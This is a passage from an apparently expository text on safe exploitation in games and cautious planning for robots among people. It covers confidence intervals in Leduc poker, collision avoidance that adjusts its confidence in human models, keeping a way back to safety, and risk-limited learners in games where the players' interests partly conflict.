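The safety check doesn't make learning faster. Li and Huang's formula gives a confidence interval that extends about 35 percentage points either side of the observed frequency after 40 observations, and 19 points after 150. A match of 800 hands provided between 40 and 155 observations per group of situations, so the learner could detect only large deviations. Detecting a change from 10% to 28% takes roughly 1,000 observations.

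With a form of interval better suited to longer matches, the learner found something to exploit in more of the twelve subtler opponents as play went on: one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a best response could have exploited to win at least 1.3 chips a hand. The learner gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered hardly ever came up.

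Much like a learner that stays out of every meeting, this one starts from a policy that is safe against everyone, and it may keep to that policy for a very long time because the policy yields little evidence. Unlike that learner, an equilibrium player in poker still sees its opponent act in every hand.

### Games too large to solve

Calculating an exact worst case requires going through the entire game. The calculation took 3 milliseconds in Leduc, where a player can face 288 distinguishable situations, while computing the response itself took almost 7 seconds. Even the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em has nearly 10¹⁸ states, far too many for this calculation.

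Programs for large games work with simplified versions of them or look only a few moves ahead. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) shows that existing robust responses fail when combined directly with limited look-ahead, and proposes a version that works.

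Another option is to lower the standard. If a program's ordinary play in a large game is already exploitable, it can't guarantee the security level whether it adapts or not. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes requiring only that adapting to an opponent not make the program more exploitable. A developer can use this standard without solving the game, but the program keeps any weaknesses in its ordinary play.

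### Robots that notice when their predictions fail

A robot among people can check whether a person is behaving as predicted and become more cautious when the person isn't, even though the robot has no equilibrium policy to fall back on and no complete list of what people might do.

Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, use a model much like the one in inverse planning. A person is more likely to take an action the better it serves their supposed goal:

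P(action) is proportional to exp(λ × value of the action)

The robot estimates λ rather than assuming a fixed value, and uses it as a measure of confidence in its own model. High values of λ become more probable when people do what the model predicts, which narrows the predictions, while other behaviour makes low values more probable and spreads the predictions out.

Suppose a person can walk straight on or step to either side, and a sidestep is 1 point worse for their supposed goal. The robot considers two possibilities, a λ of 3 (the model fits well) and a λ of 0.3 (it fits badly), and starts out 90% sure of the first. The person then steps to the left twice:

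| Steps to the left so far | Probability that the model fits well | Probability that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

If the robot accepts at most a 10% risk of collision, it can plan to pass on the left at first but has to look for another route after the person sidesteps once. It doesn't need to know why the person moved. They may have another goal, or they may be avoiding someone the robot's model ignores.

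The robot must also allow for its own errors, since wind or momentum may carry it off its planned path. Bajcsy and colleagues do this with *reachable sets*. A reachable set contains every state a system can reach, given limits on its motion and on disturbances. They treat path-following as a pursuit game in which the planned path is as hard as possible to follow and the wind is the worst they allow for. Solving this game in advance gives the greatest distance the robot can stray from its path. The robot then surrounds its planned path with a margin of that size, and rejects the plan if the predicted probability that a person is inside the margin exceeds a threshold at any moment.

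The demonstration used two small quadcopters flying around two people walking through a laboratory. Each quadcopter replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds, and the one with lower priority had to avoid the other's planned path. A demonstration on this scale can't show how rare collisions would be in everyday use. The quadcopters also relied on a motion-capture system to locate everyone.

The margin around the path holds for any wind within the assumed limits, but the protection against people holds only if their movements stay within the robot's predictions. The robot widens those predictions only after somebody has done something unexpected. A person who behaves predictably until the last moment is therefore the most dangerous, because the robot is already close while its predictions are still narrow. The threshold also applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole journey can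 exceed it.

Later planners use the same principle. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu's 2026 planner for cars widens its safety margin as the variance of its estimate of a driver grows, and the planner in *Deception Game* also guards against people who mislead it on purpose. But in a dense crowd, wider predictions bring back the freezing robot problem.

### Keeping a way back

A robot can protect itself against surprises by always keeping a safe way out. For a ground robot, the simplest way out is usually to stop.

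Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres to stop. A person walking at up to 1.5 metres per second can cover 2.25 metres in that time, so their reachable set is a circle of that radius. If the robot keeps at least 3.4 metres away, it can stop before they meet, whatever the person does. If the robot travels at half a metre per second, a gap of about 0.9 metres is enough. A robot that slows down near people can therefore get fairly close to them and still guarantee that it can stop in time.

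Zhu and colleagues require every action their robot takes to leave it a likely way back to safety. The robot starts with a set of places it knows to be safe. It adds another place only if that place is probably safe and some action leads from there back into the set with probability at least τ. It then takes only actions that are likely enough to keep it within the enlarged set. Each step of a retreat may fail, so a longer retreat is less certain. With τ at 0.95, a retreat of three steps may succeed only 86% of the time.

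The rule checks whether the ground along the retreat is safe, but not whether another rover will be in the way. The robot predicts the other agents' behaviour only one step ahead. If they move, or learn to follow it, they may block a retreat that was open when the robot set out. A fallback manoeuvre therefore protects a robot from other agents only if they can't block it.

### When interests are partly shared

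The poker guarantees require a game that has two players and zero-sum payoffs and is small enough to solve. In such a game, any equilibrium policy guarantees the security level, but in other games an equilibrium policy may guarantee nothing. In the example of the two learners whose paths cross, going straight earns 10, giving way earns 8 and a crash loses 50. It is a Nash equilibrium for either learner to go straight while the other gives way. If each learner plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and crash. Giving way is the only safe choice because it earns 8 whatever the other learner does.

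With more than two players, the others may also coordinate against the learner, so playing an equilibrium strategy may no longer protect it, even in a zero-sum game.

Damer and Gini propose a method for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The learner assumes that its co-player will act as predicted with probability w and will otherwise play its best response to the learner's policy. It chooses the policy that earns most on that assumption, among those whose worst case is at most r below its security level. It estimates w from the co-player's past behaviour, and raises r after gains and lowers it after losses, as in McCracken and Bowling's rule.

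The Traveller's Dilemma shows how much a learner can gain this way. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who chose the lower one gets 1 extra and the other loses 1. Any matching pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium, but above 1, a player loses nothing by going one lower than the other, so play can slide down to 1. Choosing 1 is also the safe choice, because it guarantees 1 point. However, a learner known to choose 10 would get at least 8 from a co-player that cared only about its own payoff, because that co-player does best by choosing 9 or 10. If the co-player chose 1 out of spite, the learner would get 0. Choosing 10 therefore risks only 1 guaranteed point for a likely gain of at least 7.

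In experiments with 100-round games, Damer and Gini's method did well against a co-player of this self-interested kind, while the restricted Nash response quickly led to both players choosing 1. Against a co-player that tried to minimise the learner's payoff, their method eventually fell back to the safe choice. In another game, it was slower to react to a co-player that watched for 50 rounds and then began to exploit what it had seen. By then, the learner had built up a large risk allowance and a strong belief that the co-player wasn't responding to it.

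A worst-case limit doesn't help if the co-player can do the same damage whatever the learner does. Damer and Gini give the example of a punishing move that leaves the learner with a bad result regardless of its own action. The security level is then that bad result, so every policy counts as perfectly safe and the limit lets the learner trust its prediction completely. To guard against such a move, the learner would need to estimate how likely the punishment is after each of its actions.

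An outside option that others can't affect avoids this problem. In the running example, staying out always earns 1, so the learner can measure its losses from there. Suppose it starts with an allowance of 5 points, the most it can fall behind in one meeting. It meets a partner only when its allowance is at least 5, adds 2 after a good meeting and subtracts 5 after a bad one. However its partners act or adapt, its total over N rounds is never below N − 5. This limits the actual loss, not just the expected loss, because the payoffs are certain once the partner has acted. The learner still uses its model to decide which partners are worth meeting, but a wrong model can't put it more than 5 points behind staying out every round.

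Without a starting allowance, the learner could never begin, because staying out never puts it ahead. A small allowance would still leave some learners too cautious. In the population where 80% of partners are cooperative, one learner in five would lose all 5 points in its first meeting and stay out from then on.

When the learner loses 100 points in a bad meeting instead of 4, it needs an allowance of 101 before it can meet anyone. If it met partners in a random 1% of rounds, its worst expected loss would fall to about 1 point a round, but the first exploiter it met would still take all 100 points. Cutting the stakes of a first meeting to a tenth reduces the required allowance to 10.1, and that limit holds in every case.
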